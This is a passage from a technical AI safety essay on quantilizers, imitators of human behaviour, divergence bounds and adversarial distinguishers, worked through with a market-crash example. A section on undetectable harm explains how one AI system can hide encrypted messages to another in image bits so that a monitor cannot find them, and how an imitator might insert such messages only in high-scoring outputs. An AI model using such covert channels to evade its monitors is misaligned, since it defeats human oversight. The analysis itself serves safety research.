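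*From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (Gu, Mitra and Javidi, 2026) defines a training objective for exploration that follows the same progression, moving from KL through an average ratio to the worst-case ratio as one parameter rises. As it rises, the least-explored option increasingly dominates the gradient. The designer has to supply the target weights, which for an imitator would be the human probabilities, and the imitator's designers don't have those.

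### What an error of 0.01 now allows

Let E be a set of actions, such as those that crash the market. The data-processing inequality also holds for Rényi divergences, so the term for E alone is no larger than the whole sum:

$$H(E)\left(\frac{M(E)}{H(E)}\right)^{\alpha} \le e^{(\alpha-1)D_\alpha(M\|H)}.$$

Solving for M(E) gives the rare-event inequality, and dividing by q gives the bound for the quantilizer:

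$$M(E) \le \left(e^{D_\alpha(M\|H)}\,H(E)\right)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}, \qquad Q(E) \le \frac{1}{q}\left(e^{D_\alpha(M\|H)}\,H(E)\right)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}.$$

With order 10 and an error of 0.01, M can give the crash a probability of at most 0.000004, which becomes 0.04% after selection. (Solving the exact two-outcome condition lowers this to 0.031%.)

At order 2 the inequality is too pessimistic. Even for a perfect imitator, with a divergence of zero, it would let a one-in-a-million event rise to one in a thousand, because the exponent is one half. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a sharper bound for chi-squared:

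$$M(E) \le H(E) + \sqrt{\chi^2(M\|H)\,H(E)}.$$

For the crash, the second term is the square root of 0.01 × 0.000001, or 0.0001. The quantilizer then crashes the market in about 1% of its decisions, whereas the general inequality allows up to 10%.

| Measure | Largest M(crash) at an error of 0.01 | Largest probability after selection | Error that keeps M(crash) within 2 × H(crash) |
|---|---|---|---|
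| Reverse KL | 0.00157 | about 16% | 0.00000039 |
| Chi-squared | 0.000101 | about 1% | 0.000001 |
| Rényi, order 10 | 0.000004 | about 0.04% | 0.00011 |
| Log of the largest ratio | 0.00000101 | 0.0101% | 0.69 |

A chi-squared guarantee reduces the absolute risk a great deal, but as the last column shows, it keeps the crash within twice its human probability only if the chi-squared error is as small as that probability. Higher Rényi orders do better because the inequality allows a rare event's probability to grow by a factor of about H(E)^(−1/α). For a one-in-a-million event, that factor is 1,000 at order 2, 4 at order 10 and 2 at order 20. Keeping the factor to 2 for a one-in-a-trillion event takes order 40. The order needed to hold the factor fixed therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/H(E).

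These measures also give finite bounds when costs have no known ceiling. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument works for any cost function:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_H[c] + \sqrt{\chi^2(M\|H)\,\mathrm{Var}_H[c]}}{q}.$$

In the earlier example, one in a trillion human decisions is a trade that loses $1 billion. With a reverse KL of 0.01, the quantilizer's expected loss could reach about $52 million per decision. A bound of 0.01 on the chi-squared divergence limits the expected loss to $10,000. The same bound on the Rényi divergence of order 10 limits it to about $1.60, and on the log ratio to 10.1 cents, compared with 10 cents for a perfect imitator. However, the chi-squared guarantee depends on the variance of the cost under human behaviour. Designers who don't know what the harm is are unlikely to know this variance, and a very rare disaster can make it enormous while the average cost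 stays small.

### Long sequences

Mironov proves that Rényi divergences of the same order add up over a sequence of steps, provided the limit at each step holds regardless of what happened earlier. At order 10, an error of 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps adds up to 10. Under the rare-event inequality, the plan of 1,000 small trades could then have a probability as high as 0.032, more than enough to fill the selected fraction. If the error is 0.001 per step, the plan's probability after selection is at most about 0.1%.

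A ratio cap that holds in both directions gives a much better result than multiplying the caps. Suppose that at every step neither M(a)/H(a) nor H(a)/M(a) exceeds 1.01. Mironov proves that for T steps with log ratios between −L and L,

$$M(S) \le \exp\left(2L\sqrt{T\ln\frac{1}{H(S)}}\right)H(S)$$

for any set S of sequences. With T = 1,000 and a human probability of one in a million, the multiplier is about 10, compared with 21,000 from multiplying the caps. The crash plan then has a probability of at most about 0.1% after selection.

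The improvement comes from errors cancelling across steps, so that along a typical sequence the log ratio rises and falls instead of growing steadily. A sequence can still reach a ratio of 21,000, but only if people follow it far less often than once in a million attempts. The earlier imitator that made the crash plan nearly certain doesn't meet the two-way condition, because although it overrated each step of the plan by only 1%, it underrated departures from the plan by a factor of more than three. So over many steps, the human-to-imitator ratio can affect the cost bound as well as usefulness.

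### Capping the ratio with exceptions

Chi-squared, reverse KL and every Rényi divergence above order 1 share one defect with the pure ratio cap. They are infinite if the imitator gives any probability at all to an action that humans never take, and a Bayesian imitator will do exactly that in unprecedented situations. The remedy is to allow a small additive slack d:

$$M(S) \le C\,H(S) + d \quad\text{for every set } S.$$

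The poisonous burrito now uses up only 2^(−200) of the slack.

The cost bound follows almost as easily as before. Let c lie between 0 and c_max, and apply the guarantee to the set of actions that cost more than t, for every t in that range:

$$\mathbb{E}_M[c] = \int_0^{c_{\max}} M(c>t)\,dt \le \int_0^{c_{\max}} \big(C\,H(c>t)+d\big)\,dt = C\,\mathbb{E}_H[c] + d\,c_{\max}.$$

Selection multiplies this by at most 1/q, so

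$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] \le \frac{C\,\mathbb{E}_H[c] + d\,c_{\max}}{q}.$$

As with total variation, the slack d must be small compared with q, and the bound is vacuous once d reaches q. In the running example with C = 2, the bound allows crashes in at most 1.02% of decisions with a slack of 0.0001, 0.03% with 0.000001, and 0.0201% with 0.00000001, which is almost the same as with a pure cap of 2.

For a given C, the smallest possible d is the total amount by which M exceeds C times H:

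$$d = \sum_a \max\big(M(a) - C\,H(a),\,0\big).$$

Information theorists call this the *hockey-stick divergence*, after the shape of the graph of max(x − C, 0). At C = 1 it is the total variation distance. The Hellinger bound for behaviour cloning also has this form, with C = 2 and d = 2D², so ordinary training can provide this kind of guarantee when the bound's assumptions hold.

The same inequality is a standard definition in differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics without revealing much about any individual. There, H and M are the distributions of a published result with and without one person's record, and e^ε and δ replace C and d. Contributing a record therefore makes any bad outcome at most e^ε times as likely, plus δ. Mironov reports the standard advice to keep δ far below 1/N, where N is the number of contributors, because otherwise a system could satisfy the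 definition and still expose some people's records completely.

Mironov also warns against treating δ as a single kind of failure, since it may cover outcomes that exceed the cap only slightly or a complete breach. Likewise, a quantilizer's slack of 0.000001 may consist of many trades a little over the cap, or of one ruinous trade that no person would make. A quantilizer's designers have an extra reason for caution, because a quantilizer selects for exceptions that score well, while those in a published statistic occur by chance.

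Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, give C and d a concrete meaning. They ask how many samples from one distribution a selector needs to pick one that looks like a sample from another. Choosing among n samples, by any rule, makes no outcome more than n times as likely. So if a selector choosing among n human actions could reproduce the imitator's behaviour to within a total variation distance of d, the imitator satisfies the guarantee with C = n. Such an imitator is hardly more dangerous than a person who considers n options and picks the worst.

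Their results show how many samples are needed under a bound on each divergence. If only total variation is bounded, no number of samples is enough to reproduce the target arbitrarily closely. A bound on KL requires about exp(KL/d) samples, and one on chi-squared about χ²/d, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a divergence of 0.01 and d = 0.000001, reverse KL requires about e^10,000 samples and chi-squared about 10,000. A Rényi divergence of order 10 requires only about five.

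Converting a divergence into a single pair (C, d) loses information. An imitator satisfies a curve of guarantees, with a smaller d for each larger C, and Mironov objects to describing a system by one point on such a curve. If the probability of a particular harm under H is known, a designer who has a chi-squared or Rényi bound should apply it directly to that harm.

### A precedent in lattice cryptography

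Cryptographers faced a version of the imitator problem in digital signatures. The signature scheme BLISS draws random numbers using a table of stored probabilities. Its security proof assumes these probabilities are exact, but a computer has to round them, so the working scheme samples from a slightly different distribution. An attacker plays the role of the optimizer, looking for any way to use the difference to forge a signature. The designers want forgery to remain extremely improbable, so it is a rare event like the crash.

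*Improved security proofs in lattice-based cryptography* (Bai, Langlois and colleagues, 2015) works out how precisely the table must store its probabilities under different measures. In its example, an attacker can study 2^64 signatures, and the forgeries considered succeed with probability 2^(−128).

| Measure used in the proof | Bits of precision needed | Size of the table in bits |
|---|---|---|
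| Statistical distance (total variation) | 207 | 6,003 |
| KL divergence | 168 | 4,872 |
| Largest ratio | 79 | 2,291 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 40 | 1,160 |

When rounding error is measured by statistical distance, the total must be smaller than the forgery probability, just as a total variation guarantee requires an imitation error smaller than the probability of the crash. When it is measured by the largest ratio, the required precision no longer depends on the forgery probability. If the ratio over all the signatures is at most 2, rounding at most doubles an attacker's chance of success, however small that chance was.

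Order 2 gives a weaker guarantee, though its figure of 40 bits looks even better. If a forger succeeds against the rounded scheme with probability 2^(−128), the guarantee implies only that the forger would succeed against the ideal scheme with probability at least about 2^(−257). This gap comes from the same exponent of one half. Bai and colleagues say that the order-2 reduction is not tight and recommend it only where tightness is not a concern.

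The precedent supports ratio guarantees for rare events, but the cryptographers had an easier task than an imitator's designers. They knew the exact probabilities, so they could compute the effect of rounding each one, and they could improve the ratio by storing more bits. An imitator's designers don't know the exact probabilities under H, and log loss does not bound reverse KL, chi-squared or the higher-order Rényi divergences.

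### Chi-squared penalties on the agent

Researchers who train agents and language models have also begun to replace KL with chi-squared. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study a stated reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. Optimizing the stated reward can take an agent to situations where the correlation breaks down. They prove that the improvement in true reward is at least

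$$\frac{\sigma}{r}\left(\text{improvement in stated reward} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where r is the correlation, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy, and the improvement in stated reward is in units of its own standard deviation. The chi-squared divergence compares how often the agent and the base policy visit each combination of situation and action. If the expression in brackets is positive, which the designers can test, the agent has truly improved on the base policy.

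In a simulator where an agent gives insulin to diabetic patients, the stated reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The base policy got a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and an agent with no penalty got −599. A chi-squared penalty on visits improved this to −47.6, but a KL penalty on visits did nearly as well, at −48.9. The usual KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, slightly worse than the base policy. Most of the gain came from comparing visits instead of actions, because small changes in dosing led to very different glucose levels.

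Chi-squared did modestly better than KL in a language-model test, with a true reward of 16.94 against 16.81, and KL did slightly better in a pandemic simulator. These are medians over five runs, using whichever penalty strength gave the best true reward. A designer who cannot observe the true reward could not choose the strength that way.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) explains more directly why the chi-squared penalty helps. With rewards between 0 and 1, a KL penalty of weight β caps the agent's probability ratio to its base model only at e^(1/β). Adding a chi-squared penalty lowers the cap to 1 + 1/β, up to constant factors. At β = 0.001, that is roughly 1,000 instead of e^1000. The chi-squared penalty thus gives the agent a usable cap on this ratio, which a quantilizer has by construction.

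The chi-squared penalty was tested by training Pythia-1b, a language model that is tiny by current standards, to write summaries that people prefer. It was compared with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers and implicitly uses a KL penalty. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. With β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, the two methods were about equal, with the chi-squared version winning 56.5% of comparisons and DPO 55.8%. After four passes, the chi-squared version won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. With a tenth of the penalty, the chi-squared version won 51.6% after four passes and DPO 0.5%. Although the model is tiny, the difference under weak penalties is too large to be noise.

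All these results concern the distance from the agent to its base model, and none bounds the distance from the base model to the humans it imitates. Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation must hold on the base policy's behaviour, so a correlation measured on human behaviour might not hold for an imitator.

The running example shows how much the second distance matters. A 0.01-quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of at most 99 from its base. Another agent held to that limit, with H itself as the base, can crash the market in about 1% of its decisions, compared with 38% under the corresponding KL limit and 0.01% for the quantilizer. If the base is instead an imitator of H with a chi-squared error of 0.01, an agent under the same limit can crash the market in about 10% of its decisions.

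## An imitator trained against a distinguisher

Taylor's cost bound covers every non-negative cost function, including ones that no computer could evaluate. Finding the best agent under the bound is a game against an opponent who picks the worst cost function. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, saw no tractable way to play this game. Designers also couldn't train a model to play it in the usual way, because they don't have the cost function. Christiano proposed limiting the opponent to cost functions that are efficient to compute and that a model can learn.

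Developers would then train two models in parallel. One acts, and the other searches for a cost function on which the first does much worse than people do. This is similar to apprenticeship learning, which alternates between finding a score that separates the expert from every imitation so far and finding a policy that does well on that score.

Let F be a set of feasible tests, each of which gives every action a number between 0 and 1. The restricted guarantee is

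$$\mathbb{E}_M[f] \le C\,\mathbb{E}_H[f] + d \quad\text{for every } f \text{ in } F.$$

If the cost divided by its ceiling c_max is one of these tests, the quantilizer's expected cost has the same bound as under a ratio cap with additive slack. The utility function doesn't have to be testable, because selection multiplies each action's probability by at most 1/q however the utility function ranks the actions. But the cost has to be testable before anyone acts. A crash is easy to recognize afterwards, but this guarantee needs a model that can predict the crash from the proposed trade.

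### Betting at odds

Taylor suggested that an adversarial game could enforce such a guarantee without anyone learning the cost function, and pointed to a game Christiano had described. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a human, Hugh, and an AI system, Arthur, each produce an action, and a second AI system, Eva, guesses which is which. Eva receives 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, and Arthur receives the opposite. In Taylor's variant, the guessing system bets at some chosen odds that the imitator produced the action. Christiano agreed, but noted that the game covers only learnable cost functions.

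Suppose the bettor sees equal numbers of human and machine actions, unlabelled, and may stake f(a) on any action a. If the machine produced it, the bettor wins f(a). If a human did, the bettor pays C times f(a). The expected profit for each pair of actions, one from each source, is

$$\mathbb{E}_M[f] - C\,\mathbb{E}_H[f].$$

So if no available bet earns more than d, the restricted guarantee holds. An all-knowing bettor with stakes of up to 1 would bet on exactly the actions where M(a) exceeds C times H(a), and would earn the hockey-stick divergence, which at even odds is the total variation distance.

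To see why the odds matter, suppose human traders buy in 50% of decisions and the imitator buys in 60%. Humans make the crash trade with their usual probability of 0.000001, while the imitator makes it with probability 0.0001, which is 100 times too high.

| Rules of the bet | Profit from purchases | Profit from the crash trade |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds, stakes up to 1 | 0.1 | 0.000099 |
| 2 to 1, stakes up to 1 | 0 | 0.000098 |
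| 2 to 1, stakes up to 1,000,000 on rare trades | 0 | 98 |

At even odds, the imitator can reduce its losses about a thousand times more by correcting its purchases than by correcting the crash trade. Ordinary adversarial training has this weakness because it rewards the distinguisher for telling the two sources apart on average. Scoring the distinguisher by log loss, as is usual, doesn't help, because the crash trade would still add less than 0.0001 nats. At 2 to 1, betting on purchases loses money, so the crash is the only profitable bet, but its profit is still tiny.

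The large stake changes that, because a bet of 1,000,000 on the crash trade wins 100 on average when the imitator acts and loses 2 on average when humans do. The bet works like the cost function in Taylor's converse proof, which puts all the cost on one action. If training brings the average profit from this bet below 1, the imitator's crash probability is at most 0.000003, and the quantilizer's is at most 0.0003. The bettor still has to find the right trade, and the bet pays off in only about one in 10,000 of the imitator's decisions.

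In Taylor's comment, the bettor compares the base distribution with whatever system acts, which could be the quantilizer itself. The odds should then be 1/q, or 100 to 1, since a perfect quantilizer can make an action up to 100 times as likely as people do. With the imitator above, the quantilizer crashes the market in 1% of its decisions. Even with stakes of at most 1, betting on the crash earns 0.0099, about 100 times as much as the same bet against the imitator. This arrangement also doesn't penalize errors in the part of M that the quantilizer discards. However, developers must repeat it for every new utility function.

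### What the dense model theorem adds

An imitator might pass every test even though 1% of its actions are strange, and the quantilizer then selects that 1%. The dense model theorem limits how strange those actions can look. Ben Green and Terence Tao proved the original version while showing that the primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions. Roughly, if a set, even a very sparse one, is indistinguishable from the whole domain under some class of tests, then any subset that makes up a sizeable share of that set is indistinguishable from some subset that makes up a sizeable share of the domain.

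Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues (2008), in *Dense Subsets of Pseudorandom Sets*, call a distribution D "δ-dense" in B if D never makes an outcome more than 1/δ times as likely as B does. With δ = q, this is the quantilizer's cap, so Q is always q-dense in M. Their theorem takes the uniform distribution as the reference, which human behaviour is not. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, give a version for any two distributions on a finite set. Applied to Q and H, its premise is that

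$$q\,\mathbb{E}_Q[f] \le \mathbb{E}_H[f] + \varepsilon$$

for every f in an enlarged class of tests, built by combining tests from F. This holds if no test in the enlarged class gives M and H averages more than ε apart. There is then a distribution P that is dense in H, with a density of q minus a constant multiple of ε, and every test in F gives P and Q nearly the same average. The difference is at most a constant multiple of ε/q.

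P's expected cost is at most about 1/q times the humans' for every cost function, whether or not the tests can check it. Q resembles P only in ways the tests can check. P is some fraction of human behaviour, not necessarily the best-scoring one, and nothing guarantees its usefulness beyond what the tests measure.

The proof by Reingold and colleagues is by contradiction. It assumes that no such P exists, so that for every distribution within the human caps, some test distinguishes it from Q. A standard result about two-player games then gives a single weighted average of tests that works against all of these distributions. Ranking human actions by this average and keeping the top fraction q gives another quantilizer. No distribution within the caps scores higher than this quantilizer, but Q does. Since Q is a fraction q of M, the imitator M must give too much probability to actions that score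 above some threshold, by an amount of the order of q times the difference in scores. A test for that threshold would have distinguished M from H, which contradicts the premise.

In the running example, an imitation error of 0.01 and q = 0.01 give an error of about 1 after selection. Tests only range from 0 to 1, so the theorem then guarantees nothing. An error of 0.01 after selection requires an imitation error of about 0.0001. Keeping the added probability of a crash to 0.0001 requires an imitation error of 0.000001, the same as under total variation.

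No better proof can remove the factor of 1/q. *Comparing computational entropies below majority* (Impagliazzo and McGuire, 2020) gives an example that carries over easily. Suppose humans choose from a group of high-scoring trades 0.9% of the time and the imitator does so 1% of the time, an error of 0.001. A 0.01-quantilizer selecting from M always trades from the group, while a distribution within the human caps can do so at most 90% of the time, so the error grows from 0.001 to 0.1.

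Betting at odds makes the theorem more useful. If no bet at C to 1 against the imitator earns more than d, dividing the resulting inequality by C gives

$$\frac{q}{C}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[f] \le \mathbb{E}_H[f] + \frac{d}{C}.$$

The theorem then gives a P with a cap of about C/q and an error of the order of d/q. For the imitator that buys too often, the error at even odds is 0.1, which is ten times q, so the theorem guarantees nothing. At 2 to 1, d is 0.000098, so the error after selection is of the order of 0.01 and the cap is about 200. This guarantee is meaningful but still too loose for the crash.

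The distinguisher also needs a larger class of tests. In Impagliazzo and McGuire's version, it must be able to take majority votes over a number of tests proportional to log(1/q)/η², where η is the error allowed after selection. Ignoring the constant, for q = 0.01 that is about 46,000 tests when η = 0.01 and about 460 million when η = 0.0001.

Votes matter because many small differences can add up. If people buy in half of 10,000 independent decisions and the machine buys in 51%, a test of any one decision gives a difference of only 0.01. But the machine buys in a majority of the decisions about 98% of the time, while people do so about half the time. Impagliazzo and McGuire use similar biased coin flips to prove that the theorem can fail for tests too simple to take majorities. A neural network can compute a weighted vote in a single layer, so for a learned distinguisher the number of tests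 is probably a greater obstacle than taking the vote.

### Harm that no feasible test detects

A restricted guarantee leaves out some harms by design, and Taylor et al. give an example. System A draws pictures of cats, and system B checks that A is not sending secret messages to a third system, C, in the lowest-order bits of the image. In a picture with no hidden message, those bits are random. A and B have C's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, but only C has the private key needed to read one. B then has no effective way to find the messages, even if B is more intelligent than A.

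These ratios can be very large. Suppose a picture has 1,000 low-order bits and the encryption uses 500 random bits. A given message then has at most 2^500 encrypted forms among 2^1000 possible strings, so an honest picture contains it with probability at most 2^(−500). An imitator that always includes the message makes it at least 2^500 times as likely as the human does, yet no feasible bettor makes a profit. The dense model theorem still holds, but it guarantees resemblance only under feasible tests, which does not protect against C.

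Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* lists avoiding this problem as an advantage of log loss. An imitator that puts the message in every picture assigns zero probability to human pictures without it, so its log loss is infinite. But if the imitator puts the message in only half of the pictures in the top 1% by utility, and otherwise copies people exactly, its expected log loss rises by just 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007 nats. The distinguisher doesn't detect the message either, because high-scoring pictures are as common as they should be and their low-order bits look random. A 0.01-quantilizer samples only from that top 1%, so half of its pictures contain the message.

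Ordinary training doesn't reward an imitator for hiding messages, so it would do so only if it had some purpose of its own. Plagiarism can occur without any such purpose. Taylor et al. describe a system that is supposed to write original novels and instead copies one with a simple rewriting scheme. A reader with both books side by side would notice at once, but a search for matching text might miss it, and finding the source among all published novels is much harder than copying it. A weak distinguisher also misses larger errors. If it can judge grammar but not content, the imitator learns only to be grammatical.

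Distinguishers have one practical advantage over log loss, which doesn't show whether a model is bad in absolute terms. As Arbital points out, if people always solve Sudoku puzzles correctly, a distinguisher can detect that an imitator is failing by checking its solutions.

### Recognizing an inhuman plan

To catch hidden harm, Taylor proposes letting the distinguisher see the imitator's internal states, which standard adversarial training doesn't do. Taylor argues that coming up with a harmful plan takes at least as much ability as noticing it, so a distinguisher at least as capable as the imitator should recognize both the plan and that the human would not carry it out. In the cat example, the message exists in readable form inside A before A encrypts it. The distinguisher needs little ability to recognize crude plans, such as seizing the AI laboratory with weapons.

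Cohen and Hutter rely on a similar point when they argue that an imitator which took control of humanity and let it die out would be "easily distinguishable" from any human. Christiano adds that designers can also use the distinguisher after training, to reject any action it judges to be the machine's. However, even if a plan is easy to recognize, the imitator may be penalized very little for it in training. If the imitator would attempt such a plan once in a million decisions, a distinguisher betting at even odds gains about 0.000001 from spotting it, while a quantilizer that ranks the plan highest attempts it once in 10,000 decisions. Even a distinguisher that recognizes inhuman plans perfectly therefore has to bet at uneven odds, with large stakes.

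Taylor's argument also applies better to plans than to accidents. An imitator can overrate the crash trade because its training data contained few trades like it. In that case, its internal states contain no prediction of the crash, so there may be no plan for a distinguisher to find. Predicting the crash may also take far more skill than proposing the trade. The quantilizer's scoring might contain the missing prediction, since it has to forecast the trade's profits. A distinguisher with access to those forecasts could at least use them to choose which trades to examine.

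David Krueger, another AI researcher, thought a near-ideal distinguisher might be possible eventually but doubted that it would be available in time. Krueger was concerned with what could go wrong in the systems people build to imitate humans in the coming decades. The numbers above support this doubt in the case of the crash, since they require errors no larger than about one in a million against very large combinations of tests. A weaker distinguisher would still provide a guarantee for whatever costs it can detect, and a test for trades that would move the whole market may be possible long before a general test for inhuman behaviour.

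A distinguisher can also be too strong for the imitator. If people do something the machine cannot copy, the distinguisher can always tell the two apart, and the imitator learns little. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes that the human should do the task in a way that looks like the machine's work, so that both produce behaviour the other can match. This changes H, so the cost bound would refer to people deliberately acting like a machine, and their ordinary record of one crash in a million decisions might no longer apply.

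## What a finite set of demonstrations can establish

Every imitator learns about H from a finite record of human decisions. Suppose the designers have a record of n = 1,000,000 decisions, all drawn independently from H in the same situation. This assumption is generous, since real traders never face exactly the same market twice. Could any learning method use this record to produce an imitator with a proven ratio cap?

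### A ceiling without a floor

If humans take an action with probability p, the chance that it never appears in n recorded decisions is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So if an action is absent from a record of one million decisions, then with 95% confidence, humans take it with probability below about 0.000003.

If an action never appears in the record, that gives only an upper bound on H(a), but the cost bound needs a lower bound. To certify that M(a) is at most C times H(a), the designers must show that H(a) is at least M(a)/C. A record without the action is compatible with H(a) = 0, so if M gives the action any positive probability, no value of C is safe to claim. The crash trade has a 37% chance of being absent from a record of a million decisions.

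If the crash appears once in n decisions, the 95% lower limit on its human probability is about 0.05/n. A model that copies the observed frequency of one in a million could therefore be overrating the crash by a factor of 20. To show with the same confidence that such a model overrates it by at most a factor of 2, the designers would need nine appearances, or about nine million decisions. This covers only one action, chosen in advance. To certify thousands of actions at once, they would need more confidence in each, and therefore more appearances.

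Gilbert and McMillan (2018) prove a general version of this result in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*. They show that no test with a finite number of samples can verify that an algorithm is differentially private in the strict sense, which caps likelihood ratios in both directions, if the tester can only run the algorithm. Their proof uses an output that is rare under one distribution and either similarly rare or far rarer under the other. For an imitator, this could be a strange trade to which M gives a probability of one in a billion, while humans make it either once in a billion decisions or once in a billion billion. The ratio of M's probability to the human probability is 1 in the first case and a billion in the second, but a record of a million human decisions would almost certainly contain no such trade in either case. With a longer record, the same problem remains for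 rarer trades. Knowing M's probabilities exactly doesn't help, because they are the same in both cases.

*On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2022) shows that estimating the largest ratio is impossible at any level of precision or confidence, as is verifying a claimed one. The result also covers Rényi divergences of order above 1.

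By contrast, a cap with additive slack can be tested with a finite number of samples. Gilbert and McMillan give such a test, and the number of samples it needs grows with the number of possible outcomes and with the inverse square of the error allowed in the slack. For caps below 2, any test that works in the worst case needs on the order of a trillion samples to measure the slack to within one in a million.

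Each paper also gives an assumption that makes the strict cap measurable by supplying the missing lower bound on probability. Gilbert and McMillan assume a known minimum probability for every outcome. Gorla and colleagues assume that actions lie in an interval of length L and that their density has a slope below 2/L². If such a density were zero anywhere, it would integrate to less than 1, so every action must have positive density. This is reasonable for noise that engineers add on purpose, but for human behaviour it means assuming that people sometimes do everything the agent could do, including what the designers worry about most.

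### The probability of everything nobody did

Even if we can't estimate the probability of each unseen action, we may be able to estimate their total probability. Statisticians call the total probability of all outcomes absent from a sample the *missing mass*. The standard estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the fraction of the sample made up of outcomes that appear exactly once. If 20,000 trades appear once each in the million decisions, the Good–Turing estimate is 2%. This works because a decision picked at random from the record is new relative to the others exactly when its trade appears once in the full record.

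The estimate's absolute error is small. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) cites earlier work showing that, for any distribution, the error is of the order of 1/√n up to logarithmic factors, or about 0.001 for a million observations. Because two trades rarely match exactly, near-duplicates matter too. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) extends the theory to them by considering the probability that a new observation resembles some value seen exactly k times, under any notion of resemblance fixed in advance. For k = 1 and a million observations, its bound puts the root-mean-square error of the natural estimator below 0.005. But the crash has a human probability of 0.000001, and an error of 0.001 or 0.005 is too large for either estimate to be informative about events that rare.

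The designers want a small *relative* error, but Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no estimator of the missing mass achieves this for every distribution. They start from a distribution in which each outcome is half as likely as the one before, then split each outcome after the first into two, with shares of a quarter and three quarters in either order. Two distributions that differ in one of these orders can produce identical samples but have missing masses in the ratio 7 to 5. An estimate depends only on the sample, so it is the same for both distributions and wrong for at least one. Mossel and Ohannessian choose the order again at each scale to build a single distribution on which a given estimator keeps failing as the sample grows.

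The theorem guarantees only a relative error above 0.0001, with probability above 0.0001. It doesn't rule out estimating the missing mass within a factor of 2, which would be accurate enough for a ratio cap. But a cruder argument shows that no fixed record can guarantee even that accuracy. If every trade in the record appears many times, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, and the true missing mass could be 10^(−7) or 10^(−70).

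Learning becomes possible again under assumptions about the rare outcomes:

- **Heavy tails.** If the number of outcomes seen exactly once is expected to keep growing without limit, the Good–Turing estimate has a relative error that shrinks to zero. Power laws meet this condition. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018), in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, show that when the j-th most common outcome has a probability proportional to j^(−1/α), with α between 0 and 1, the relative error shrinks like n^(−α/2), and no estimator does better across all such distributions. Ignoring constants, a million decisions give an error of about 3% at α = 0.5 but 50% at α = 0.1.
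- **A simple parametric family.** If each outcome is a fixed fraction as likely as the one before, the common outcomes reveal that fraction, and a formula then gives the probability of the rest.

The first assumption suits language and perhaps trading, but even there we may be unable to know how many demonstrations are enough. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) studies a generalization of the missing mass for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. The Good–Turing approach eventually works for each distribution in the class, but no guarantee holds uniformly over the class without stronger assumptions about the tail.

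A more basic limitation is that the missing mass is a single total for all unseen actions. Even if the designers knew that it was exactly 2%, an imitator could match that total and put all of it on the crash. That exceeds q, so the quantilizer would crash the market every time. A parametric family does determine how the missing mass is divided, because it gives a probability to every action, but the probabilities for actions nobody took rest on the assumed family and can't be tested against the record.

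Standard estimators nevertheless move some probability from common outcomes to rare ones so that, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) explains, no unseen outcome gets a probability of zero. Kalai and Vempala show that a calibrated language model trained on arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, generates falsehoods at a rate close to the missing mass. The model gives unseen statements about the right total probability, but it cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones. If half of such facts appear only once in the training data, about half of what the model generates about such facts is false.

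Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, drop the assumption of calibration. Suppose humans ever place at most 10,000 different orders, a billion possible orders are missing from the record, and each missing order is equally likely to be one that humans place. Then a model that gives any probability to missing orders has at least a 99.999% chance of giving some to an order that humans never place. For that order, the ratio of the model's probability to the human probability is infinite, so the ratio has no finite cap. With 99% confidence, at least 99.9% of the probability that the model gives to missing orders is on ones that humans never place.

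The weak point is the assumption that all missing orders are equally plausible. An imitator that has seen orders for 100 and 300 shares can sensibly expect one for 200, and Kalai and Vempala exempt facts that follow from rules, such as arithmetic. Such generalization may be accurate, but it comes from the learner's assumptions, which are least reliable for strange, high-scoring trades. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that models made fewer false statements when they were deliberately miscalibrated towards well-learned facts. This is related to the idea of an imitator that deliberately underestimates human probabilities.

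### One demonstration per situation

So far the record has contained a million decisions made in the same situation. A real record is closer to one decision in each of a million different situations, so nobody observes the probability of an action given the situation.

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies this case for a yes-or-no outcome. The goal is an interval that contains the outcome's true probability in a new situation 95% of the time, whatever the distribution. Barber proves that if no situation repeats, such an interval must also contain the outcome itself, coded as 0 or 1, 95% of the time. When the true probability is always one half, the interval's average length is at least 0.95, however large n is.

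Suppose the outcome is 1 if a trader makes the crash trade and 0 otherwise. It is 0 in all but one decision in a million, so the interval must include 0 at least 94.9999% of the time. An interval that includes 0 gives no lower bound above 0, and more data won't change that.

To see why, compare two groups of traders. In the first, every trader has a one-in-a-million chance of making the trade in every situation. In the second, the situation determines whether a trader makes the trade, and one situation in a million leads to it. If we see only one decision per situation and assume nothing about which situations are alike, the two groups' records look the same.

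The difference matters when the harm depends on the situation. Suppose traders sell a large block of shares in 1% of decisions, always when the market is deep enough to absorb it. A model whose inputs leave out market depth may give the sale a probability of 1% in every market. That is exactly right on average but too high in thin markets, where people never make the sale and it causes a crash. If the sale scores highest, a 0.01-quantilizer using this model makes it every time, including in thin markets.

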